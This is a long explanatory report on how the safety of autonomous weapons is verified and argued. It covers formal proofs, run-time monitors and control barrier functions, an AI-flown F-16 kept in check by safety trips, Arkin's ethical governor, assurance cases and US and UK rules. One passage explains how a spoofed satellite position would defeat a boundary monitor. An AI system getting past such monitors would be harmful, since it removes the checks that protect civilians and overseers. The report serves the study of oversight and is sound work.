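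Model checking is good at finding faults like the one that, in Hawley's account, led to the 2003 loss of the American F/A-18. Patriot's software could be in automatic or semi-automatic mode, with its launchers on standby or ready and a threat reported or not, which makes eight combinations. An engineer would have had to think of the property to check, which is that an order to make the launchers ready never causes a launch by itself. Given that property, a model checker would have found the counterexample (automatic mode, launchers on standby, a reported threat) without anyone suspecting that combination.

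*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an illustrative design for a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear store. A program called a safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the motors. The wrapper slows the robot if radiation passes one threshold, and at a higher threshold stops it until somebody fetches it. In both modes, the wrapper ignores the operator's commands. A model checker checked all 209 states of the wrapper and confirmed that the program can never get stuck.

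The robot must also stay out of no-go zones. The researchers used a probabilistic model in which every move carries some chance of straying into one. If that chance were 1%, a robot that made all four moves of its patrol would stray with a probability of about 3.9%. The calculation is exact, but the 1% usually has to come from testing.

A formula can also fail to match its description in words. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. Their formula requires only that the two occur together at some point in the mission, so a robot that ignored one warning and slowed down at the next could satisfy it. A separate check in the same paper links each radiation reading directly to a speed, so the mistake probably did no harm. A similar mistake in a weapon's specification could give a commander a correct proof of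 the wrong property.

Recognition software is harder to verify because nobody can write down the property that matters. Engineers have tools that may be able to prove that a slight change in brightness will not change how a trained neural network classifies a given picture. To prove that the network never classifies a tractor as a tank, they would need to define a tractor in terms of pixel values. Farrell and colleagues say that engineers still need languages for specifying correct perception.

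### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

With a run-time monitor, engineers don't have to prove anything about the main controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify. The drone also carries a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify, such as "brake and hover". Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the drone within its limits if it took over a moment later. If not, the monitor switches to the backup immediately.

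Pilots already rely on such programs. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic ground collision avoidance, which compares an aircraft's path with the terrain ahead. When the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. It matters most for military jets, whose pilots can black out in hard turns.

The monitor's guarantee does not depend on the main controller, so it remains valid after software updates to that controller. If developers retrained the invented drone's recognition software, testers would have to measure its false alarm rate again, but a proof that the drone stays inside its square would still hold. The guarantee does require a backup that works. Abeywickrama and colleagues' robot can simply stop and wait, but a hovering drone eventually runs out of battery and must come down somewhere with its warhead.

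### When must the monitor act?

Suppose the invented drone flies straight at the boundary at 30 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, or 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres. If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking, the drone covers another 15 metres, so the monitor must act by the time the drone is 105 metres from the boundary.

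| Speed towards the boundary | Braking distance | Distance covered during the delay | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 7.5 m | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 15 m | 105 m |
| 60 m/s | 360 m | 30 m | 390 m |

The model's braking rate can be wrong. If a tailwind cut it to 4 metres per second squared, the drone would need 127.5 metres to stop and would overshoot the boundary by 22.5 metres. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to be a turn. At 30 metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, the turning radius is about 92 metres, and the drone needs extra room while it rolls into the bank.

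Caution also reduces the area the drone can use. A crude monitor that stopped the drone whenever it came within 105 metres of an edge, whichever way it was flying, would close off a fifth of the two-kilometre square. A better monitor would use only the drone's speed towards the boundary.

#### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions let the drone fly close to a limit without sudden interventions. An engineer defines a safety margin *h*, which is positive when the drone is safe and zero at the limit. For the invented drone, *h* can be the distance to the boundary minus the distance the drone needs to stop. At 300 metres from the boundary and 30 metres a second, *h* is 300 − 105 = 195 metres. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that the controls can always satisfy this condition:

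d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The engineer chooses the function *α*, which is zero when *h* is zero and grows as *h* grows. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all at zero.

Suppose *α*(*h*) is 0.2 × *h* per second. With a margin of 195 metres, the drone may lose up to 39 metres of margin a second, so it can continue at full speed. At a steady 30 metres a second, it reaches the permitted rate when the margin is 150 metres and the drone is 255 metres from the boundary. It then has to slow down, gently at first. As long as the condition holds, the margin shrinks no faster than a decaying exponential, so it never reaches zero.

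Ames and colleagues prove that a drone that starts with *h* at zero or above and always obeys the condition never leaves the safe region. If an error or a gust pushes it out, *h* becomes negative and obeying the condition brings it back. To interfere as little as possible, the monitor can choose the permitted command closest to the main controller's. A stricter rule that the margin must never shrink would be just as safe, but a drone that started from a hover could never get closer to the boundary.

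The theorem holds only if the drone can always carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition. If the engineer had used the plain distance to the boundary as the margin, with the same *α*, the drone would have to start slowing 150 metres from the boundary at 6 metres per second squared, which is harder than it can brake.

#### A false position

These calculations all use the drone's estimate of its position. Suppose a false satellite signal puts the estimate 500 metres west of the true position while the drone flies towards the eastern boundary. When the estimate reaches 105 metres from the boundary, the monitor makes the drone brake, but the drone is already 395 metres past the boundary and comes to rest 500 metres outside. A monitor using a control barrier function would slow the drone earlier, but the drone would still end up about 500 metres outside, because the monitor would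 apply the condition on *h* to the estimated position. The rule about disarming the weapon also fails if it uses the same estimate.

Engineers can program the drone to compare the satellite signal with its motion sensors and camera, and to disarm the weapon if the readings disagree. They can also widen the margin by the largest error they expect. If the position could be wrong by 500 metres in any direction, the drone would have to stay 500 metres from every edge of the square by its own estimate, leaving it only the central quarter.

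### Verified robots outside the laboratory

Farrell and colleagues compare 11 projects, four of which show how far these methods have come for robots that work away from people.

| Robot | Methods | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that grips space debris | Proofs, run-time monitors, simulation, tests on a rig | Proofs of some requirements; monitors caught faults that engineers had planted | Assurance that results in simulation carry over to hardware |
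| Underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables | Checks of its neural network and of the whole control loop, run-time monitors, simulation | Results for both the network and the loop | Dealing with uncertain surroundings that the vehicle only partly senses |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Model checking of its program, run-time monitors, simulation | Run-time monitoring and a separate safety system | Enough evidence for the nuclear sector to accept autonomy |
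| Robots in a French Army challenge | Simulation and physical experiments | Preliminary results from particular scenarios | Guarantees for important behaviours in the field |

The underwater vehicle's safety calculations account for unknown currents. While the vehicle moves, its software calculates the full range of positions it could reach under the estimated conditions and can check that range for obstacles. This is safer than predicting a single path, but a wider range of possible currents leaves the vehicle less room to move.

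In the nuclear project, the safety system has to be physically separate from the control system, so that one fault cannot disable both. An armed drone built this way would carry a separate processor and position sensor for the monitor. The extra hardware would be affordable on a large aircraft, but harder to justify on a cheap drone whose target-lock module costs $150.

The military project has the least evidence of the four. Operators in a vehicle work with robots to reach successive lines without the other side detecting them. The organisers have not decided which tasks the robots must do autonomously. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that a robot will stop and warn the operators when it cannot navigate, or retrace its path when it loses contact. A monitor could in principle enforce both behaviours, since they depend on position and the radio link. The comparison comes from a 2024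 workshop, so some of these gaps may have narrowed.

A fire-fighting drone in the same collection comes closest to a search-and-attack mission. It searches a building's wall for a fire, flies up to it and sprays it. Its engineers have modelled its software in detail and can generate tests from the model to check the drone's behaviour. The main unsolved problem is whether the drone has recognised the fire correctly. Spraying the wrong window wastes water, but the same kind of mistake by an armed drone could kill someone.

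### An AI pilot inside 200 limits

The US Air Force has run monitors alongside a machine-learned pilot in a real fighter jet. The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School uses to try out flight control software. In December 2022, developers loaded it with AI software that had flown simulated dogfights, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an announcement by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

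The jet already had a "safety trips" system from the late 1990s, which checks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but said flying with them was no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

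The Air Force reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). They sometimes revised the flight control software within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024). Nobody could have tested each version thoroughly at that pace, and the teams could still fly new versions in large part because of the old monitor.

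In September 2023 the AI flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. An aircraft at that speed covers the distance in little more than a second, so a safety pilot would have had almost no time to react to a sudden wrong turn. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off in these dogfights, and DARPA claims in a video that the jet never violated human norms for safe flight.

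These claims come from the organisations that ran the programme. They do not include a count of how often the automatic trips stepped in, so we cannot tell how much of the safety came from the AI and how much from the monitor. The results concern only safe flying. The trips did not have to check whether the other aircraft was an enemy, because everyone knew that it was not.

#### Control barrier functions in the air

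In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor based on control barrier functions on the same jet. This time it supervised a human pilot, who was told to try to break the limits. The monitor predicted where the jet would go if it began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It mixed the pilot's commands with those of the backup, giving the backup more weight as the safety margin shrank.

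The jet completed all 14 test points in five flights. It stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and did not cross a virtual fence, even when the pilot steered hard towards it. The researchers had limited the g-force to 4 g, but it exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. In earlier trials, the same approach stopped a quadrotor at a fence from more than 100 km/h. A quadrotor flies much more like the invented drone than the jet does.

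Fourteen clean trials would rule out only a failure rate above about 19%, even if they had been independent and typical of real flights. They are mainly useful as a check on the mathematics, since they show that a model that ignores wind and treats the aircraft as a single point can still be good enough to keep a jet within its limits. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops this technology, but the paper does show the overshoots and bobbing.

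#### Later flights

In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts in eight flights, steering the jet into position against a T-38 trainer. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) also mentions a parallel trial of stronger safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set. It gives no results for those rules, which matter more than the intercepts for an unsupervised drone.

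DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 with an added kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war. All of these flights had a human in the cockpit who could take over, but the invented drone would have only its backup controller.

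### What a monitor cannot measure

A monitor can enforce limits on anything the drone can measure, such as its position, height, speed, elapsed time, number of attacks and whether its weapon is armed. It could also block an attack when the classifier's score is below a threshold. But a proof that the drone never attacks when the score is below 0.93 does not establish how often an object that scores 0.95 is actually a tractor.

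Engineers could use a second recognition program, trained on different pictures, as the monitor. Suppose it rejects 90% of the first program's false alarms and accepts 95% of its correct alarms. The invented mission would then produce about 0.2 false alarms and 1.8 correct ones, so 10% of alarms would be wrong instead of 51%. But the 90% is a measured rate that depends on the terrain, the weather and the enemy, and it may fall in the conditions that also confuse the first program.

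At Zaporizhzhia, a monitor with an accurate map of the buildings might have kept the drone from flying into the apartment block. The drone would then have been more likely to reach the propane tanks that its developers had apparently trained it to attack.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor", a monitor meant to enforce the law of war. The program stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition on a list drawn from the law of war, or that the robot's orders do not call for. For the remaining attacks, it estimates the harm to civilians from the available weapons and directions of attack, and blocks the attack if every option would cause too much harm.

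The governor is a good candidate for formal verification because it is software. Engineers could prove that it never allows an attack on an object labelled "surrendered" or "hospital". A ban on strikes near hospitals marked on a map would work much like the boundary rule, as long as the map and the drone's position were accurate.

Other rules depend on facts that a person or another system has to supply. If the classifier labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the governor finds no prohibition and allows the attack, so the invented mission's 1.98 false alarms would pass through it. To apply the rule against attacking people who have surrendered, the governor needs information about whether a crew inside a closed vehicle has given up. If it treats a missing answer as "no", it will allow some unlawful attacks, but if it treats a missing answer as "perhaps", it will block almost every attack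 on a vehicle with a crew. The estimate of civilian harm has the same problem, since a camera above a house cannot count the people inside.

Arkin argues that such a robot could eventually follow the law better than human soldiers do, because it would not kill out of fear or revenge, though he does not claim it would be perfect. A governor would stop some attacks that an angry soldier would carry out, such as one on a clearly marked hospital. Whether it would do better overall depends on how often its inputs are wrong, compared with how often a soldier would misjudge the same scenes, and a proof about the governor cannot establish that.

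The governor also enforces only the rules its owner gives it. It could have blocked the Zaporizhzhia attack if its list of prohibited targets had included petrol stations in cities, but the army that sent the drones there would have written that list.

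## How is the argument for fielding such a machine made and judged?

A commander deciding whether to launch the hypothetical drone may have a test report, a proof about the boundary and a monitor. None of these alone shows that the drone is safe enough for tomorrow's mission, so engineers combine them in an *assurance case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. If it deals only with safety, they usually call it a safety case.

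Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste also recommend them, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks infusion pump makers for them.

### Claims, evidence, argument and assumptions

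A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the drone never attacks outside its area". *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists test results, simulations, formal reviews and specifications as kinds of evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are what the argument relies on without proof. Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and smaller claims branching down until each one ends in evidence.

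*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a top claim for any AI system's assurance case, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks". A weapon's intended outcome is destruction, so its assurance case must specify which harm counts as a risk and how much of it is acceptable.

### A small case for the invented drone

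Suppose the top claim is that the drone is acceptably safe to search up to four square kilometres of summer farmland for armoured vehicles, in daylight, for up to 20 minutes. "Acceptably safe" means no more than one wrong strike in 100 missions. Four other claims support the top claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence in hand | Evidence still missing | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The drone attacks only inside its area and time limit | Proof for a simple model of the drone | Flight tests of the monitor and the disarming, including under jamming | Position errors stay within the safety margin |
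| B. In the stated conditions, it mistakes at most 1 in 10,000 other objects for a target | 300 trials without an error, enough only for a limit of 1% | Error-free trials on almost 30,000 different objects | The test objects resemble those in the area |
| C. In other conditions, it detects the change and holds its fire | None | Tests in snow, fog and jamming, and against people playing the enemy | The enemy's tactics resemble the ones in the tests |
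| D. It does not attack people or objects that match the profile but are protected by law | None | No accepted method | Nobody surrenders or falls wounded between launch and impact |

If claim B is true, mistaken identity causes a wrong strike in at most about 0.7% of missions. That leaves about 0.3% for everything else that could go wrong, including surrender, for which nobody can supply a figure. A commander could make claim D easier to support by flying only where enemy crews are unlikely to surrender, but the evidence for that would apply only to a particular place and time, so people would have to collect it again before each mission.

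The argument from the four claims to the top one fails because it assumes that a wrong strike can happen in only four ways: outside the limits, through a mistake in familiar conditions, through a mistake in unfamiliar ones, or against a protected target. In Zaporizhzhia the drone apparently hit a wall on its way to the object its software had picked, and all four claims could be true of a drone that did the same. The argument needs a fifth claim, about obstacles, and filling in the table would never have shown that.

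### Two methods from York

Researchers at the University of York have published the best-known methods for building such cases for autonomous machines. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers only the part of a system that learns from data, while SACE covers the whole machine. Both give developers reusable patterns of argument to fill in while they build the system, rather than afterwards.

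AMLAS has six stages. Developers work out which safety requirements fall on the learned component, translate them into measurable requirements, then gather evidence about the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the real system. In the guidance's example, the system must identify pedestrians near a crossing. The measurable version is that no rectangle drawn around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole person. Read literally, this allows a rectangle that is too small and cuts off the legs. Liezenga and colleagues' detectors made that kind of error when they left out gun barrels, so a drone maker who copied the wording would not have caught it. Gaps like this show why AMLAS tells developers to validate their requirements before going further.

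Developers must also account for any person who is supposed to catch the software's errors, including that person's automation bias. A case for a supervised drone that cites the operator as a safeguard would need figures for how many false alarms operators actually stop.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to software that recognises pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The method calls for 34 pieces of documentation. The team published a complete safety case, but it covers only a demonstrator tested in a simulator under a narrow set of conditions. AMLAS deals mainly with software that learns from labelled examples and then stops learning, so a weapon that kept learning in use would fall largely outside its scope. Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon almost certainly could not undergo the testing that armies require.

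*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, revised by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), has eight stages. Developers define the operating conditions, look for hazardous scenarios, specify how the machine must behave to avoid them, and carry those requirements down through the design. They then deal with failures, operation outside the defined conditions, and verification. Developers must also argue separately that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough, and for the drone, they should have considered walls at this point.

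The stage on operation outside the defined conditions corresponds to claim C. Developers must show that the machine recognises when it reaches the limit of those conditions, crosses it safely, and can keep risk low beyond it. The last requirement is hard for an armed drone to meet, because it cannot simply stop and wait as a patrol robot can.

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE to trains that exist only as concepts. The civil drone closest to the invented one is the mine-inspection drone in Farrell and colleagues' collection. Its developers listed hazards such as collision, fire and explosion, and made a safety case part of the project. The drone has no target, so its safety case contains nothing like claim D.

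SACE has gaps that matter for a weapon. It covers work done before deployment but not the checks made during use. It does not cover several machines working together, as in a swarm, and it leaves law and ethics to other guidance. It also relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", just as AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. An army can therefore follow both methods without anyone having decided whether one wrong strike in 100 missions is too many.

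### UL 4600 and British defence practice

UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for judging products that operate without human supervision, mainly driverless cars. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards and topics that the case must address or give a reason for leaving out. It also requires independent assessment, and measurements during use that would show when a claim is no longer true. It does not specify how safe the vehicle must be. The lorry company Aurora based its safety case framework, published in 2021, partly on UL 4600. An armed drone's developers could reuse the structure, but they would have to add topics such as decoys and surrender, because the lists come mostly from road traffic.

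The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI. Developers must define the operating conditions, show safe behaviour when inputs fall outside them, and include the risks of AI in the system's wider safety case. They must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and after an update they must test old behaviour as well as new. Under the directive, "AI must not be adopted" if there is too much uncertainty about the assurance itself.

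The directive says that data should be balanced, and that rare objects may need more examples than they have in real life. This helps the software learn to recognise tanks, but testing on balanced data could mislead a buyer of the invented drone. In a test with 100 tanks and 100 other objects, the drone would raise 95 correct alarms and one false one, so about 1% of alarms would be wrong. In the invented area, with its 2 targets and 198 other objects, 51% would be wrong. Testers therefore have to correct for the real mix before anyone quotes the result.

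Under JSP 936, developers whose AI replaces an existing method may be able to argue that its risk is acceptable because it is no riskier than that method. This test is sensible for route planning, but applying it to a search drone requires a comparison with soldiers, which the published experiments on military target recognition have not made.

The ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. It does not publish a list of systems that comply, so outsiders cannot tell how close any weapon is to complying. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying, faces similar difficulties. It noted a lack of specific standards for certifying safety-critical AI (Military Aviation Authority,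 2024). A year later it warned that AI may bring risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case, and said it could not yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation" (Military Aviation Authority, 2025). Such mitigation means designing the rest of the aircraft to contain the AI's mistakes, for instance with a monitor.

The ministry's supporting tools include a template for a model card, a short document that describes one AI model, its purpose and its known weaknesses. A card for the complete weapon, or *system card*, would have to cover more, because many failures come from interactions between components. For the invented drone, it would list the approved terrain and weather, the largest position error the monitor can tolerate, the number of drones one operator may supervise, and the date of the last test of the current software. A commander could read it in five minutes,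 unlike the full case.

### Rerunning the argument when something changes

A safety case describes a machine as it was when engineers finished writing the case. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose *continuous assurance*, in which engineers rerun checks and update the argument throughout the machine's life. They demonstrate rerunning the checks on their design for a robot that patrols a nuclear store.

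Engineers list the properties they care about in a file. Each time someone saves the file, a program runs the model checker and updates the diagram of the argument, which has one supporting claim for each property, with the result attached as evidence. Because nobody copies the results by hand, an old result is less likely to remain in a new document. Suppose better data show that the robot's chance of straying into a no-go zone is 2% per move, not the 1% in the paper's model. The chance of straying over four moves would rise from 3.9% to 7.8%, and the program would put the new figure in the argument.

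Someone still has to decide whether 7.8% is acceptable. Of the 17 properties in the demonstration, 11 return a number and 6 return a yes or no. The paper's model shows why a person must read the numbers. The robot uses 20% of its battery on each move at full speed, so it completes its four-move patrol with 20% left. The model checker would record this as a successful mission, although the model treats 30% as the safe minimum.

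The automation has gaps, too. The program reacts when someone saves the list of properties. From the paper's description, if only the model of the robot changed, the old results would stay in place until someone saved that list again. Engineers also manually link the second verification tool's results and manually label claims that are awaiting evidence.

The remaining two parts are plans. While the robot works, monitors would reopen a claim if an assumption behind it failed or a confidence score fell below a limit such as 0.95. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to renew based on its cost and importance for safety. *ACCESS* (2024) also builds development around an evolving assurance case, using an autonomous underwater vehicle as its example.

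Retraining the invented drone's recognition software would reopen claims B and C but not A. After a first snowfall, the top claim would no longer cover the mission. It is difficult to find out that something has changed. The nuclear robot reports to a monitoring station, but an army whose drones have no link would have to rely on reconnaissance, supervised flights and test launches from each batch.

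### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to assurance cases is that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this confirmation bias among the standard criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and a poor record of capturing uncertainty.

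The worst known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, whose purpose was to find such dangers.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, reviewed the loss for the government and reported in 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Because the aircraft had flown for some 30 years, the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left roughly 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified without making this clear to its customer. The ministry's project team accepted the work. QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent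 advice, had not read the reports.

An army could easily make the same assumption about a drone that has flown 500 missions without a known wrong strike, particularly if nobody inspects what it hits. An engineer could have found the Nimrod's obvious physical faults by looking, but nobody can see a fault in a neural network that way. A careless case for the drone would therefore probably be harder to expose.

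Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who operate the equipment help write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong. His review also led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

### Stating the doubts and putting numbers on them

An independent reviewer can ask the questions that authors avoid, but the Nimrod review shows that independence is useless if the reviewer doesn't do the reading. One answer is to make the authors write down their doubts. Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might be false a *defeater*, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage them. For claim B, an entry might record that all the test tractors came from two manufacturers, name the person who raised this, and state that tests on ten other makes would settle it.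 The doubt stays open until somebody does those tests. If a case for an armed drone lists only three doubts, a reviewer can ask why, which is easier than finding the missing ones unaided.

Software may take over some of the reviewing. *LLMs as Judges* explores whether language models can review assurance cases automatically. A model could plausibly spot a claim that has no supporting evidence, but it could not tell whether testers had really flown over 30,000 different objects.

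Engineers have also tried to express confidence in the whole case as a number. Suppose experts are 95% confident in each of the four claims about the drone. If the claims were independent, the confidence that all four are true would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. But they are not independent, since jamming could undermine the first three at once. Without knowing how the claims are connected, one can say only that the figure lies between 80% and 95%. The 95% for claim D would also be a guess, because no accepted method exists for testing it, yet the calculation would give it the same weight as a figure from 30,000 trials.

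Another approach scores the case by the share of listed doubts the engineers have removed, such as 9 out of 10. If an engineer then lists five more doubts, the score falls to 9 out of 15, although the drone is as safe as before. Rewarding high scores would therefore discourage engineers from looking for doubts, and so would a rule that let a drone into service above a set score. The scores are still useful for comparing two versions of the same case or finding its weakest claim.

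### Who judges the case?

In Britain the Ministry of Defence buys the drone, oversees its testing, and includes the forces that will use it. Under the ministry's directive JSP 936, each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. Its board sends a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's top civil servants. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level. For large or risky projects, the directive recommends an ethics manager and independent checks, but the manager may already have another job in the organisation if they can show enough independence.

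These arrangements can work when the reviewer's career does not depend on the project. The Military Aviation Authority is separate from the teams that buy aircraft, though it still belongs to the ministry. A defence minister can shrink a reviewer inside the department, as the 2025 staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office showed.

Secrecy makes outside review harder. If the case includes the fact that the drone's detection rate collapses in snow or when a vehicle carries a particular pattern of paint, publishing it would show the enemy how to avoid detection. But a ministry could keep the weaknesses secret and publish the top claim, the structure of the argument, the acceptable rate of wrong strikes and the name of the reviewing body. Outsiders could then notice if a case had no claim about obstacles or surrender. They could not check the evidence themselves, so the ministry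 would need reviewers with security clearance from outside its chain of command, such as a parliamentary committee's own specialists or experts from an allied country. JSP 936 calls for as much transparency as security allows but does not require any of these measures.

Flaws in a secret safety case may be discovered only after people have died. The Nimrod's crew were British, a coroner held an inquest, and their families pressed for answers until the government commissioned a review with access to the documents. If a drone strike mistakenly killed a farmer in another country, there would be no British inquest, and his family might never learn that a safety case existed.

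## What do the rules require today?

Apart from agreements on landmines, no treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. The general law of war applies to them, and each state can add its own rules. One of the most detailed public examples is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which binds only the American military. It requires testing for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and two reviews by senior officials for some, but it bans no type of weapon.

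### Which weapons need senior approval

Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, three people must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before it goes into service, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from both reviews.

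| Exempt weapon | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Drone with terminal guidance only | It has no autonomous mode at all |
| Local defence of bases and crewed vehicles | Warship's missile defence | An operator supervises; targets are equipment, not people; the attack is too fast or too large to handle otherwise |
| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles | Gun protecting an uncrewed boat | An operator supervises; targets are equipment |
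| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons | Jammer that brings down drones | Targets are equipment |

The invented search drone fits none of these, because it attacks and nobody supervises it. Adding a mode in which the operator picks each target would not exempt it, since weapons with both modes still need approval. Commanders in the field cannot bypass the procedure either. For example, they would need approval to reprogram an exempt defensive gun to hunt vehicles.

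For smaller programmes, "formal development" begins only after an early design review, so a laboratory could build and fly a prototype of the drone before any senior official had looked at it. The second review is harder to avoid because it applies to any weapon the department makes available for operational use, including one bought through the faster purchasing routes.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how large a change must be to count as substantial. Sending the drone to snowy forest after approval for summer farmland would probably require a new review. Correcting its mistake about two tractors probably would not, although retraining the software to fix one error can introduce others. A working group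 of officials can advise on such cases, but only when the service that owns the weapon asks.

### What the reviewers check, and how to skip them

At the first review, officials look mostly at designs and plans. They must verify that people will be able to exercise appropriate judgement, that the weapon will stay within limits of time and area, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that a test plan exists. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and someone must be in place to notice changes in its surroundings, its input data or the way soldiers use it.

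In "cases of urgent military need", any one of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply under a waiver, but the senior reviewers no longer check whether the testing was adequate.

Outsiders have little idea how often any of this happens. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Members of Congress may learn more. Under a provision described in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, the secretary of defence would notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Part of that notice could be classified.

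### The rewrite ordered in June

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and required it to review the text every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive is the best available guide to what the department requires.

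In the memorandum, Trump justifies hurrying by arguing that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the military's adoption of AI, and that competitors already use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. But the memorandum also calls for AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. If the Pentagon took that definition literally, the invented drone would not qualify, because its software works in summer but fails in snow. However, the memorandum does not set a required level of performance, and it leaves the updated directive's procedure to the defence secretary.

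Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later about the risks that a rapid rewrite posed to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

A rewrite could also change a great deal through the definitions alone. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating them. If "the armoured vehicles in this square" counted as a specific target group under the new text, the invented drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, with no change to its software or false alarm rate.

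### What Congress may write into law

A defence secretary can replace a directive, but only Congress can change a statute. That is the main attraction of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on defence policy. Liang reports that the committee would put the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgement requires of a weapon:

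- operators must be able to supervise it, and to intervene or end an attack;
- a fail-safe must let a person take manual control;
- the people in charge must receive enough data to monitor it;
- it must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The department would also have to keep reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft bans using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but otherwise encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

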